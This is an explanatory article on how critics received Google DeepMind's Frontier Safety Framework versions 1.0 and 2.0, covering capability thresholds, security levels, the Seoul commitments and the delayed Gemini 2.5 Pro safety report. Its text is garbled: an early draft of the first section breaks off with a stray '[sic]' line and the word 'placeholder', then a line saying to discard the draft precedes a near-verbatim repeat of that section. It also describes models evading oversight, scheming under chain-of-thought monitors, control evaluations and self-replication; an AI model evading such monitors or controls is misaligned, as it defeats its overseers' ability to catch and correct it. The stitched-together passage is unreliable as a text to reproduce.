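# How outside critics received the revisions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

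## The first version of May 2024 and its early critics

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses its *Frontier Safety Framework* to look for dangerous abilities in its frontier models and decide what protection those models need. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, such as Google's Gemini family. Google DeepMind published version 1.0 on 17 May 2024 and has revised it three times, on 4 February 2025 (version 2.0), 22 September 2025 (3.0) and 17 April 2026 (3.1). In 2024 Google wrote the rules, ran the tests and could change either without anyone else's approval. Outside readers therefore watch the revisions closely, because a change of a few words can lower or raise what the company expects of itself.

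### How the framework works

An AI company can't fully predict what its next model will be able to do. Most new abilities are useful, but a few could help someone build a weapon or break into a power grid. A safety framework is a company's plan, written before a dangerous model exists, for noticing such abilities in time. The research organisation METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) listed only four companies that had one by September 2024: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a smaller developer named Magic.

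Google defines a dangerous level of ability, tests its models for early warnings that they are approaching it, and applies safeguards if a warning comes. Google calls this a Critical Capability Level (CCL), the level at which a model without added safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set a CCL, Google's researchers take a field such as biology, identify the main ways a model could cause severe harm in it, and look for the smallest set of abilities the model would need to do so.

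A model reaches Autonomy level 1, one of Google's CCLs, when it can acquire resources by itself, rent computers with them, and keep extra copies of itself running on those computers. Google's worry in 2024 was that people would misuse such a model. A criminal normally needs staff and money to expand a fraud, but a model like this could supply both.

Waiting until a model can do all of that would be too late, so the tests have to be easier. Version 1.0 doesn't describe the tests for Autonomy level 1, but testers might give the model a small budget and see whether it can open an account with a cloud provider, or keep a program running on a rented server for a week. A model that can do several of these things probably can't yet spread copies of itself, but its successor might. Google calls these tests "early warning evaluations". The pass mark, which Google's later documents call an alert threshold,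 is somewhat below the CCL. A model that reaches it may reach the CCL before the next scheduled test.

After a warning, Google would turn to security and deployment mitigations. Security mitigations protect the model's weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Deployment mitigations limit what users can get the model to do, for example by training it to refuse certain requests or by blocking accounts that misuse it. A developer needs both, because someone who steals the weights can make the model stop refusing requests.

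### What version 1.0 contained

The document runs to six pages and a page of acknowledgements. It has seven CCLs in four domains:

| Domain | CCL | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Autonomy level 1 | Gain resources by itself and run copies of itself on rented hardware |
| Biosecurity | Bio amateur enablement level 1 | Give a non-expert significant help in developing known biological threats |
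| Biosecurity | Bio expert enablement level 1 | Give an expert significant help in developing new threats that could cause a very serious incident |
| Cybersecurity | Cyber autonomy level 1 | Fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations |
| Cybersecurity | Cyber enablement level 1 | Enable an amateur to carry out severe attacks, for example on national infrastructure |
| Machine learning R&D | Machine Learning R&D level 1 | Speed up AI research significantly, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress at a leading laboratory |
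| Machine learning R&D | Machine Learning R&D level 2 | Automate the whole of AI research at a fraction of what human researchers cost |

The machine learning entries differ from the rest because speeding up research harms nobody directly. Google reasoned that whoever controlled a model that could do this could use it to build others with the abilities in the rest of the table. Google left chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons for later versions, along with misaligned AI, meaning a system that itself acts against the people in charge of it.

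Google DeepMind wrote that it was "aiming" to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and for every three months of fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. Effective compute combines the amount of calculation used in training, model size, the amount of data and improvements in method into one number, using scaling laws, which are formulas relating those inputs to performance. If a company trains its next model with three times the calculation and a method that is twice as efficient, effective compute goes up about sixfold. Google roughly estimated that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large.

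The alert threshold has to allow for the interval between tests, so Google planned to design tests that a model would pass before it came within one interval of a CCL. A model that fails these tests should be more than a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the CCL. Google would test again by the time effective compute had grown that much, so no model should reach the CCL unnoticed. This works if abilities grow fairly smoothly with effective compute, but the buffer gives much less protection if an ability appears suddenly.

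Version 1.0 has five levels of security mitigation, from 0 to 4. Level 0 is ordinary industry practice, such as multi-factor authentication. Google matched the upper four roughly to a five-step scale from the research institute RAND, which rates developers by how capable an attacker they can stop from stealing a model. Level 1 corresponds to about RAND level 3, and level 4 to about RAND level 5. At level 4, almost no one can access the weights, and even a well-funded attacker would struggle to steal them.

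Deployment mitigations had four levels, from 0 to 3. Level 0 was general safety training and filtering, and level 1 added safeguards against the specific dangerous ability. At level 2, Google would release the model only after a red team, testers playing the attacker, had shown that the safeguards met a target. That target would come from a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a model is acceptably safe for a stated use. Level 3 meant high confidence that nobody could access the ability, and Google conceded that achieving this was an open research problem.

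Google did not connect these safeguard levels to the table of CCLs. The two scales are independent, although their numbering may lead readers to pair a "level 1" ability with a "level 1" safeguard. For Autonomy level 1, Google promised to "formulate a response plan" once a model had passed the early-warning tests.

The framework also said that if a model set off the alarm before the safeguards were ready, Google would "put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols", such as a more precise early-warning test. Either course was meant to keep models from reaching a CCL without suitable security, and to keep models with a CCL from being released without suitable deployment safeguards. The wording allowed Google to respond to an alarm with more precise testing, without pausing deployment or development.

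Google aimed to have the framework working by early 2025. In the launch announcement, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) described the text as "exploratory" and the risks as "beyond the reach of present-day models". They also warned that strong mitigations could slow innovation and narrow access to the technology, and said that Google would weigh benefits against risks. In the first press reaction, *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*, Albergotti (2024) found the effort encouraging but "light on technical details" about how Google would run the tests.

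### The Seoul commitments

Four days later, on 21 May 2024, Google and 15 other companies signed the voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024) at an international summit in Seoul. Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

Clauses II and IV matter most here. Under clause II, companies set out "thresholds at which severe risks posed by a model or system", without adequate mitigation, "would be deemed intolerable". Under clause IV, they promise neither to build nor to release a model if no safeguards can bring its risks under those thresholds. Clause VII also obliges companies to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the other commitments, unless this would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit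 to society.

Version 1.0 partly met clause II, since it gave a short rationale for each CCL, although Google described the CCLs as points of "heightened risk" and never as intolerable ones. It was further from meeting clause IV, which does not let developers test again instead of stopping. It also committed Google to little openness. AI developers normally publish a model card with each new model, describing its uses, limits and safety results, and Google now summarises its framework tests there. In May 2024, however, Google did not promise in the framework to publish results or to announce that a model had crossed a threshold. It said only that it was "exploring internal policies" on alerting outside bodies. Clause VII became important in 2025, when critics accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments over the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

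### "Weak and unambitious"

The most detailed early criticism came before the Seoul summit opened, from Zach Stein-Perlman (2024), a researcher who had been reviewing the leading AI companies' safety plans. His main complaint in *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious* was that Google hadn't committed to anything. Google used "the word “aim” a lot and the word “commit” never", and even the testing interval was only an aim.

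He also argued that Google could not have committed to the framework even if it had wanted to, because the safeguards did not depend on the test results. Google promised only to write a plan after test results raised concern, and left open what the plan would be. That also made the CCLs hard to judge. He thought six of the seven described abilities that would be a very big deal, but he did not say Google had set the thresholds too high. A high threshold can be reasonable if strong protection starts well before it, and Google hadn't said where protection would start.

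The framework's deployment mitigations dealt with users misusing a released model. Stein-Perlman was more worried about deployment inside the company, where staff might use a powerful model for AI research long before its public release, and where the model might scheme or escape. Still, he thought the four domains were good choices and the testing plans looked reasonable. He suspected that Google had rushed the document out for the AI Seoul Summit, and he had heard that its safety team had better plans.

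A senior member of DeepMind's staff clarified several points in the comments. "Deployment" meant external deployment unless the text said otherwise, although deployment level 2 also called for some safeguards on internal use. The three-month testing interval was meant to cover models already in use, which the staff member said "poor wording" had obscured. The security levels left out some measures, such as a programme against insider threats, because Google already had them in place. The team had started with deliberate misuse because it seemed likely to appear before misalignment.

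On the lack of commitments, the staff member said that Google preferred to try the framework first because the science was young, and that it was running the tests anyway. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) made the same argument that August in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*. They conceded that commentators had "accurately" noted the absence of commitments, but replied that what counts is "whether the work is actually done". Google had tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities and published the results, and they believed these results ruled out extreme risk with high confidence. The framework did not link CCLs to mitigations, and they made adding that link a high priority for future versions.

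A commenter on *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* called Google's promise of an unspecified response plan "a baseline of zero" and asked what the company would have to learn before it could commit to anything.

I think the defence works better for some parts of the framework than for others. [sic]

### Anthropic, OpenAI and Mowshowitz's review

placeholder</thinking>The draft above breaks off and contains a placeholder, so please discard it. The complete section follows.

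## The first version of May 2024 and its early critics

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses its *Frontier Safety Framework* to look for dangerous abilities in its frontier models and decide what protection those models need. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, such as Google's Gemini family. Google DeepMind published version 1.0 on 17 May 2024 and has revised it three times, on 4 February 2025 (version 2.0), 22 September 2025 (3.0) and 17 April 2026 (3.1). In 2024 Google wrote the rules, ran the tests and could change either without anyone's approval. Outside readers therefore watch the revisions closely, since a change of a few words can lower or raise the standard the company sets for itself.

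### How the framework works

An AI company can't fully predict what its next model will be able to do. Most new abilities are useful, but a few could help someone build a weapon or break into a power grid. A safety framework is a company's plan, written before a dangerous model exists, for noticing such abilities in time. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, according to its own *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy that September, and OpenAI followed in December. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) reported that only four companies had one by September 2024: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a smaller developer named Magic.

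Under the framework, Google names a dangerous ability, tests its models for early warnings of it, and applies safeguards if it finds one. Google calls the danger point a Critical Capability Level (CCL). A model that reaches a CCL may, without added safeguards, pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set one, Google's researchers take a field such as biology, work out the main routes by which a model could cause severe harm there, and look for the smallest set of abilities it would need to do so.

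A model reaches the CCL that Google calls Autonomy level 1 when it can get resources by itself, rent computers with them, and keep extra copies of itself running on those computers. In 2024, Google worried about people misusing such a model. A criminal who wants to run a bigger fraud normally needs more staff and money, but a model like this could find the money and do the work of the staff.

Waiting until a model can do all of that would be too late, so the tests have to be easier. Version 1.0 doesn't describe the tests for Autonomy level 1, but testers might, for example, give the model a small budget and see whether it can open an account with a cloud provider, or keep a program running on a rented server for a week. A model that can do several of these tasks probably can't yet spread copies of itself, but its successor might be able to. Google calls these tests "early warning evaluations",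 and its later documents call the pass mark an alert threshold. The threshold is somewhat below the CCL, and a model that reaches it may reach the CCL before the next scheduled test.

After a warning, Google would turn to two kinds of mitigations. Security mitigations protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Deployment mitigations limit what users can get the model to do, for example by training it to refuse certain requests or filtering out misuse. A developer needs both because someone who steals the weights can remove the refusals.

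### What version 1.0 contained

The document runs to six pages and a page of acknowledgements. It has seven CCLs in four domains:

| Domain | CCL | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Autonomy level 1 | Gain resources by itself and run copies of itself on rented hardware |
| Biosecurity | Bio amateur enablement level 1 | Give a non-expert significant help in developing known biological threats |
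| Biosecurity | Bio expert enablement level 1 | Give an expert significant help in developing new threats that could cause a very serious incident |
| Cybersecurity | Cyber autonomy level 1 | Fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations |
| Cybersecurity | Cyber enablement level 1 | Enable an amateur to carry out severe attacks, for example on national infrastructure |
| Machine learning R&D | Machine Learning R&D level 1 | Speed up AI research significantly, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress |
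| Machine learning R&D | Machine Learning R&D level 2 | Automate the whole of AI research at a fraction of what human researchers cost |

The machine learning entries differ from the others because speeding up research does not directly harm anyone. Google reasoned that whoever controlled such a model could use it to build others with the abilities in the rest of the table. Google left chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons for later versions, along with misaligned AI, meaning a system that itself acts against people.

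Google DeepMind wrote that it was "aiming" to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and for every three months of fine-tuning, the further training that developers give to an existing model. Effective compute combines the amount of calculation used in training, model size, the amount of data and improvements in method into one number, using scaling laws, which are formulas relating those inputs to performance. If a company trains its next model with three times the calculation and a method that is twice as efficient, effective compute goes up about sixfold. Google roughly estimated that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large.

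Google planned to design its tests so that a model would pass them, and so trigger an alert, before it came within one testing interval of a CCL. A model that failed the tests should therefore be more than a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the CCL. Google would test again by the time that increase was complete, so no model should reach the CCL unnoticed. This works if abilities grow fairly smoothly with effective compute, but the buffer is much less useful if an ability appears suddenly.

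Version 1.0 has five levels of security mitigation, from 0 to 4. Level 0 is ordinary industry practice, such as multi-factor authentication. Google roughly matched the other four to a five-level scale from the research institute RAND, which rates a developer's security by how capable an attacker it can stop from stealing a model. Level 1 corresponds to about RAND level 3, and level 4 to about RAND level 5. At level 4, almost no human can access the model's weights, and even a well-funded attacker would struggle to steal them.

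Deployment mitigations have four levels, from 0 to 3. Level 0 is general safety training and filtering, and level 1 adds safeguards against the specific dangerous ability. At level 2, Google would release the model only after a red team, testers playing the attacker, had shown that the safeguards met a target. That target would come from a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a model is acceptably safe for a stated use. Level 3 requires high confidence that nobody can access the ability, and Google conceded that achieving this was an open research problem.

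Google did not connect these levels to the table of CCLs. The scales are independent, though their numbering could lead a reader to pair a "level 1" ability with a "level 1" safeguard. For all seven CCLs, including Autonomy level 1, Google said only that it would "formulate a response plan" once a model had passed the early-warning tests.

The framework also covered what would happen if a model set off the alarm before the safeguards were ready. Google would then "put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols", such as a more precise early-warning test. Either course had to keep models from reaching a CCL without suitable security, and keep models with a CCL from being released without suitable deployment safeguards. The wording allowed Google to respond to an alarm with more precise testing instead of a pause.

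Google aimed to have the whole framework working by early 2025. The launch announcement, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), described the text as "exploratory" and the risks as "beyond the reach of present-day models". It also warned that strong mitigations could slow innovation and narrow access to the technology, and said that Google would weigh benefits against risks. In an early press reaction, *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*, Albergotti (2024) found the effort encouraging but "light on technical details" about how Google would run the tests.

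### The Seoul commitments

Four days later, on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that Google and 15 other companies had agreed to voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul. In the governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

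Under clause II, companies set thresholds at which severe risks from a model or system "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. Under clause IV, they promise neither to build nor to release a model if no safeguards can bring its risks under those thresholds. Under clause VII, they must be publicly transparent about how they carry out the rest, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society.

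Version 1.0 went some way towards meeting clause II. It gave a short rationale for each CCL, but Google described the CCLs as points of "heightened risk" and never as intolerable ones. The framework was further from meeting clause IV, which does not give developers the option of testing again instead of stopping. In May 2024 it also contained very little on openness, with no promise to publish test results or to announce that a model had crossed a threshold. Google was only "exploring internal policies" on alerting outside bodies. The company now summarises its framework tests in model cards, the documents that AI developers normally publish with each new model to set out its uses, limits and safety results. Clause VII became important in 2025, when critics accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

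### "Weak and unambitious"

The most detailed early criticism came from Zach Stein-Perlman (2024), a researcher who was reviewing the leading AI companies' safety plans. His main complaint in *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious*, published before the Seoul summit opened, was that Google hadn't committed to anything. The framework used the word "aim" many times but never "commit", and even the testing interval was only an aim.

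He also argued that the framework was too imprecise for Google to commit to, because the safeguards did not depend on the test results. Google promised to write a plan after a model triggered a warning, but didn't say what the plan would be. That also made the CCLs hard to judge. He thought six of the seven described abilities that would be a very big deal, but he did not say the thresholds were too high. A high threshold can be reasonable if strong protection starts well before it, and Google hadn't said where protection would start.

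The deployment mitigations dealt with people misusing a model, but Stein-Perlman was more worried about deployment inside the company, where staff might use a powerful model to do AI research and the model might scheme or escape. He thought the four domains were good choices and the testing plans looked reasonable. He wondered whether Google had rushed the document out for the Seoul summit, and had heard that its safety team had better plans.

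A senior member of DeepMind's staff replied in the comments that "deployment" meant external deployment unless the text said otherwise, although deployment level 2 also included some safeguards on internal use. Google had intended the three-month testing interval to cover models already in use, but the staff member said "poor wording" had made this unclear. The staff member also explained that the security levels left out some measures, such as a programme against insider threats, because Google already had them in place, and that the team had started with misuse because it seemed likely to appear before misalignment did.

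The staff member said that Google had not made commitments because the science was young and it preferred to try the framework out first, and that it was running the tests anyway. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) made a similar argument that August in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*. They conceded that commentators had "accurately" noted the absence of commitments, but replied that what matters is "whether the work is actually done". Google had tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities and published the results, which they believed ruled out extreme risk with high confidence. They gave high priority to adding the missing link between CCLs and mitigations in future versions. A commenter on the piece called the promise of an unspecified response plan "a baseline of zero" and asked what Google would have to learn before it could commit to anything.

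The "science is young" argument is a fair reason not to specify the exact protections against an ability that no model yet has, but a weaker one for not promising to test on schedule. Google was already testing, and Stein-Perlman had named regular testing as something it could commit to. By its own account, Google did meet its target date, reporting in February 2025 that it had put the framework into practice for models such as Gemini 2.0 (Google DeepMind, 2025).

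### The rival policies and Mowshowitz's review

Autonomy level 1 also shows how Google's text differed from those of its competitors. Google would write a plan, while Anthropic and OpenAI had set out specific measures for much the same ability. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required measures. A model that succeeded at half of a published list of self-replication tasks would count as ASL-3, which required a stated standard of security and a round of expert red-teaming before release. Anthropic also committed to pause training or delay release if its safety measures fell behind. OpenAI (2023) gave the rating "critical" to a model that could survive and replicate in the wild at a profit with minimal instruction. If the rating was still above "high" after mitigation, OpenAI would not develop the model further.

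Among DeepMind's rivals, Anthropic had left ASL-4 undefined, and Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI's thresholds were far too high. A commenter on his post objected that he was rewarding Anthropic for leaving the hardest part blank and penalising OpenAI for attempting it.

The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) published a longer review, *On DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework*, a month after the launch. He began with thanks, because even an incomplete framework lets outsiders see the plan and criticise it. He also liked that it covered all of Google, whereas OpenAI shared its models with Microsoft, to which OpenAI's framework did not apply. He doubted that OpenAI would follow its own framework, because it had broken a public promise about computing power for safety research. On that view, a loose framework from a company that does the work is worth more than a strict one from a company that ignores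 it, which helps Google's case somewhat.

Mowshowitz still judged the contents harshly. Google planned to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute, a longer interval than Anthropic's fourfold or OpenAI's twofold. Over a hundredfold increase, Google would test twice, Anthropic three times and OpenAI six times. He thought Google's interval was at the edge of what was acceptable, since testing less often relies more on the assumption that abilities grow smoothly. He also found it strange that Google had left out persuasion, which it had tested in Gemini 1.5, though a reader replied that persuasion was a less likely route to extreme harm.

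The CCLs alarmed him most. He called Autonomy level 1 "a five alarm fire" and Machine Learning R&D level 2 "the singularity", the point at which AI progress escapes human control. He wanted to know what Google would do about such abilities, but found "mitigation levels" and "no mitigation plans". He agreed with Stein-Perlman that the document was weak and unambitious. He did read the clause about unready safeguards too generously, as a promise to halt development and deployment, and overlooked the alternative of additional protocols.

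### Four questions for the later versions

The disputes of 2024 suggest what to look for each time Google replaces the text.

1. **Did the danger levels change?** A new domain widens the framework. A CCL that now takes a greater ability to reach narrows it, even if the list has grown longer.
2. **Did the duty to test change?** This covers how often Google tests, which models it tests, and whether the interval is still a number that an outsider could check.
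3. **Did the required protection change?** Version 1.0 tied no safeguard to any CCL, so the first such link is a gain. After that, the level of protection for the same ability can go up or down.
4. **Did the wording bind Google more or less?** The verbs matter, and so do the exceptions, above all whether Google must stop when its safeguards aren't ready or may do something else instead.

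## The February 2025 revision and the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind published version 2.0 on 4 February 2025, days before the Paris summit, which was the deadline for the Seoul signatories to publish their frameworks. On the same day, Google revised its AI Principles, the broader company rules that the framework complements. Version 2.0 attached a safeguard to most of the critical capability levels (CCLs) for the first time, as critics had asked. Google also dropped its testing interval and wrote that it might not follow the framework if other companies didn't adopt something similar. Seven weeks later it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, and critics began to focus on Google's conduct rather than the framework's wording.

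### The new danger levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) has seven CCLs, the same number as version 1.0 but not the same list. Five concern misuse and two concern models that undermine human control. "Uplift" in the CCLs' names means help beyond what a person could get otherwise.

| CCL in version 2.0 | What the model can do | Closest CCL in version 1.0 | Recommended security |
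|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift 1 | Substantially increase a poorly resourced actor's ability to cause a mass-casualty event | Help a non-expert develop known biological threats | RAND level 2 |
| Cyber autonomy level 1 | Drastically cut the cost of complete attacks on poorly defended organisations | Fully automate such attacks | RAND level 2 |
| Cyber uplift level 1 | Cut the cost of high-impact attacks to a tenth or less | Enable an amateur to carry out severe attacks | RAND level 2 |
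| Machine Learning R&D uplift level 1 | Speed up AI progress substantially, for example to double the 2020–2024 rate | Triple the pace of algorithmic progress | RAND level 3 |
| Machine Learning R&D autonomy level 1 | Automate all of AI research at a cost competitive with people using AI tools | Do so at a fraction of human cost | RAND level 4 |
| Instrumental reasoning level 1 | Understand its situation and act stealthily enough that it might undermine human control | None | None given |
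| Instrumental reasoning level 2 | Do so even when Google monitors its outputs | None | None given |

Version 2.0 adds chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons to the list. But Google dropped the CCL for helping experts develop new biological threats, and gave no reason. A model that could help a well-funded virologist design a worse pathogen, but couldn't guide a beginner, would have reached a CCL under version 1.0 but might not reach one under version 2.0. Google also made the threshold for full automation of AI research easier to reach by no longer requiring the model to be much cheaper than people.

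Zvi Mowshowitz, who had reviewed the first version, preferred the new measure of AI progress but worried that Google had raised the biological and cyber thresholds. He also asked what baseline the cost reductions were measured against. If it were the best rival model, a series of small improvements could add up to a dangerous ability without any one model crossing the threshold. Google partly answers this in its footnotes, which set the baseline for cyber uplift as the AI tools of 2024 and the baseline for CBRN uplift as no generative AI.

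The February 2025 revision removed the autonomy domain. Google DeepMind explained in a footnote that the new section on misalignment covered most of the advanced risk, and that misuse of an autonomous model called for only RAND level 2 security and no special deployment safeguards. Mowshowitz would still have tested for autonomy. The new CCLs only partly replace the old domain because they measure stealth and situational awareness, and a model could earn money and run copies of itself on rented computers without being good at either.

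### The RAND security levels

RAND's scale ranks security by which attackers it can probably stop from stealing a model's weights. Level 1 stops amateurs, and level 2 stops opportunistic attempts by professional hackers. Level 3 also stops criminal gangs and dishonest employees. Level 4 extends to routine operations by the leading state hacking groups, and level 5 to their top-priority operations. Google adopted RAND's principles but not the measures RAND suggests for each level, so outsiders have no checklist to hold it to.

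In version 1.0, the first step above ordinary industry practice had corresponded to about RAND level 3. Google now recommended level 2 for three of the five misuse CCLs, and level 5 for none. Version 1.0 had not assigned levels to CCLs, so this wasn't strictly a reduction, but it was lower than some readers of version 1.0 might have expected.

Google argued that level 2 was appropriate for CBRN because the poorly resourced people whom the model would help are unlikely to be able to steal it. But a better-equipped thief could steal the weights and post them online. On cyberattacks, Google argued that defences may improve as models do, so the net harm of a theft is unclear and may not justify expensive security. Mowshowitz disagreed. He thought every model worth releasing needed level 2 even without dangerous abilities, that any CCL required at least level 3, and that level 4 was too low for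 a model that could automate AI research. Google did say that its actual security might often exceed the recommended levels.

### Testing and review before release

In version 2.0, Google dropped the sixfold and three-month testing intervals. It said instead that it intended to test its most powerful models "regularly", along with any model that might be an exceptional jump, so outsiders can't tell when a test is overdue. Mowshowitz had found the sixfold interval too long, but he considered its removal a step back because he didn't trust the companies enough to do without firm numbers.

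Google may have had a good reason for the change. Tom Lue, Google DeepMind's general counsel and head of governance, told Semafor in *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) that a different type of capability was emerging from models that do more computation while answering. A rule based mainly on training would miss some of this capability. But Google didn't give this as its reason, and it could have kept a limit measured in months.

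The February 2025 revision made the rules for release firmer by replacing the four deployment levels with one procedure for every misuse CCL. Google's staff develop safeguards and write a safety case for them, and the model goes on general release only after a company governance body decides that the case is adequate. Google keeps updating the case after release. Under version 1.0, this kind of review applied only to the upper deployment levels.

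Mowshowitz noticed that Google now mentioned red-teaming only after release, whereas deployment level 2 had required it before release. The review also applies only to "general availability", which Google defined as public release for production use without significant restrictions. A model that Google labels experimental may fall outside that definition, even if anyone can use it.

### Deceptive alignment

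Deceptive alignment usually means that a model hides aims its makers did not intend. Google used the term more broadly, for the risk that AI systems deliberately undermine human control, and took no position on how likely this was. Its two CCLs for this risk concern whether a model could undermine control, whatever its aims.

A model reaches instrumental reasoning level 1 when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out that it could seriously undermine human control. Google would respond with an automated monitor that checks the model's written reasoning for signs of scheming. Before relying on the monitor, Google would run a "control evaluation", in which a red team tests whether the monitor catches bad behaviour. A model reaches level 2 once monitoring is no longer good enough. Google listed no safeguard for that level, only "future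 work".

Helen King, Google DeepMind's senior director of responsibility, told Semafor that the new reasoning models might make this kind of oversight easier, comparing them to a pupil who has to explain their thinking in an exam. The Semafor writer thought deceptive models were "nothing to lose sleep over". Mowshowitz took them much more seriously and was very pleased to see the section. He warned that monitoring would work only for a short time, and that relying on it could teach a model to evade the monitor. He accepted "future work" as an honest answer to a hard problem, provided Google stopped if a model reached level 2 before the work was done, which Google had not promised to do.

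### The conditional wording

Google weakened its language on pausing. In version 1.0, Google wrote that it "would" pause or take other steps if its safeguards weren't ready. In version 2.0, it wrote that its response plan "may involve" a pause.

*Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2025) also said the company would "aim to" share information with governments if a model had reached a CCL and posed an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, where sharing would help the development of safe AI. Mowshowitz welcomed this as a plan to tell governments even about risks that Google had dealt with, but the commitment covered only "unmitigated" risks. It still went further than version 1.0, which had offered only to explore the question.

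The security levels are recommendations to the whole industry, and Google might adjust them if, for example, similar models were already widely available and had caused no severe harm. The broadest condition is in the introduction, where Google DeepMind wrote that some safeguards do much less good unless every relevant developer uses them, and that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend" on whether others adopted similar ones.

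Google's reason was that security is a collective-action problem. If four companies have models that can automate AI research and only Google pays for level 4 security, a thief will steal from one of the other three, so Google bears the cost and the world is hardly safer. This argument is sound when the companies are equally advanced, but much weaker when Google is ahead, because then its model is the only one of its kind to steal. The condition also wasn't limited to security.

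Mowshowitz liked the message that everyone needs to take these precautions. A commenter on his review was less impressed and asked where the Seoul commitments allowed a company to drop its promises if others were doing worse. The commenter thought companies could publish intentions, as long as they labelled them as such and didn't present them as fulfilled commitments.

The commenter was right about the text. Google's Seoul promise not to build or release models with intolerable risks makes no exception for what competitors do. Google DeepMind later removed the condition by dropping the words "may depend" in version 3.0, though it kept the point about collective action. Version 3.1 also omits those words.

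Mowshowitz still considered version 2.0 good news overall, mainly because Google had linked abilities to safeguards and named the internal councils that would oversee the process. He thought Anthropic and OpenAI were further along.

### The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an "experimental" model without a model card. Days later, the newsletter Transformer called it one of the most irresponsible releases in recent memory. It argued that without a card, nobody outside Google could know whether the company had tested the model at all.

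On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch, in comments TIME later reported, that Google had already run safety tests and would publish the card at the production launch. She said Google used experimental releases to gather feedback from limited use, but by then it had offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, published in Fortune on 9 April, Nolan and Kahn (2025) pointed out that Google had promised the White House in 2023 to publish a safety report with every major release that advanced the state of the art. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told them that the company had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, but did not answer when they asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested it. Google had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute.

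Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after it released the model. The card lists framework tests among those Google ran "prior to release", but gives no results from them. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". He wrote on X that Google might not have finished its testing, or might have decided to withhold results until the full launch, as Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. Google told them that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate".

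Google added the framework results on 28 April. The model had not reached any CCL, but it had reached the alert threshold for cyber uplift level 1. According to the May update of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), the model solved 4 of the 12 hardest challenges in a new set of hacking tests, which Google set at the level of an experienced professional. Google thought a model might reach the CCL within months, so it began testing more often and sped up its work on safeguards. It published a longer technical report in late June.

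On 29 August PauseAI, which campaigns to pause development of the most powerful AI, published an open letter to Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Sixty UK parliamentarians had signed it, including members of the devolved legislatures, and the group's website now lists 63. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timeline for publishing safety reports, and to name the government agencies and outside groups that test each model, with dates (PauseAI, *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis*, 2025). Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI", the government's AI Security Institute (Nolan, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, 2025).

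### What the evidence supports

Critics sometimes conflated three complaints: that Google hadn't tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, that it published the results late, and that it hid who the outside testers were.

There is little evidence that Google released the model untested. It said from early April that it had run tests beforehand, and nobody has shown otherwise. It is less clear whether Google had finished the framework's own tests on this model by 25 March. The April card dated those tests to before "release", which could mean the March release or the later preview. In the May update, Google dropped that wording and gave no dates for the tests. It wrote instead that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a CCL.

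The framework's safety buffer allows that reasoning, and the buffer was wide enough here, since Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a cyber alert threshold but no CCL. But the public had been using the model for 34 days before Google disclosed the alert.

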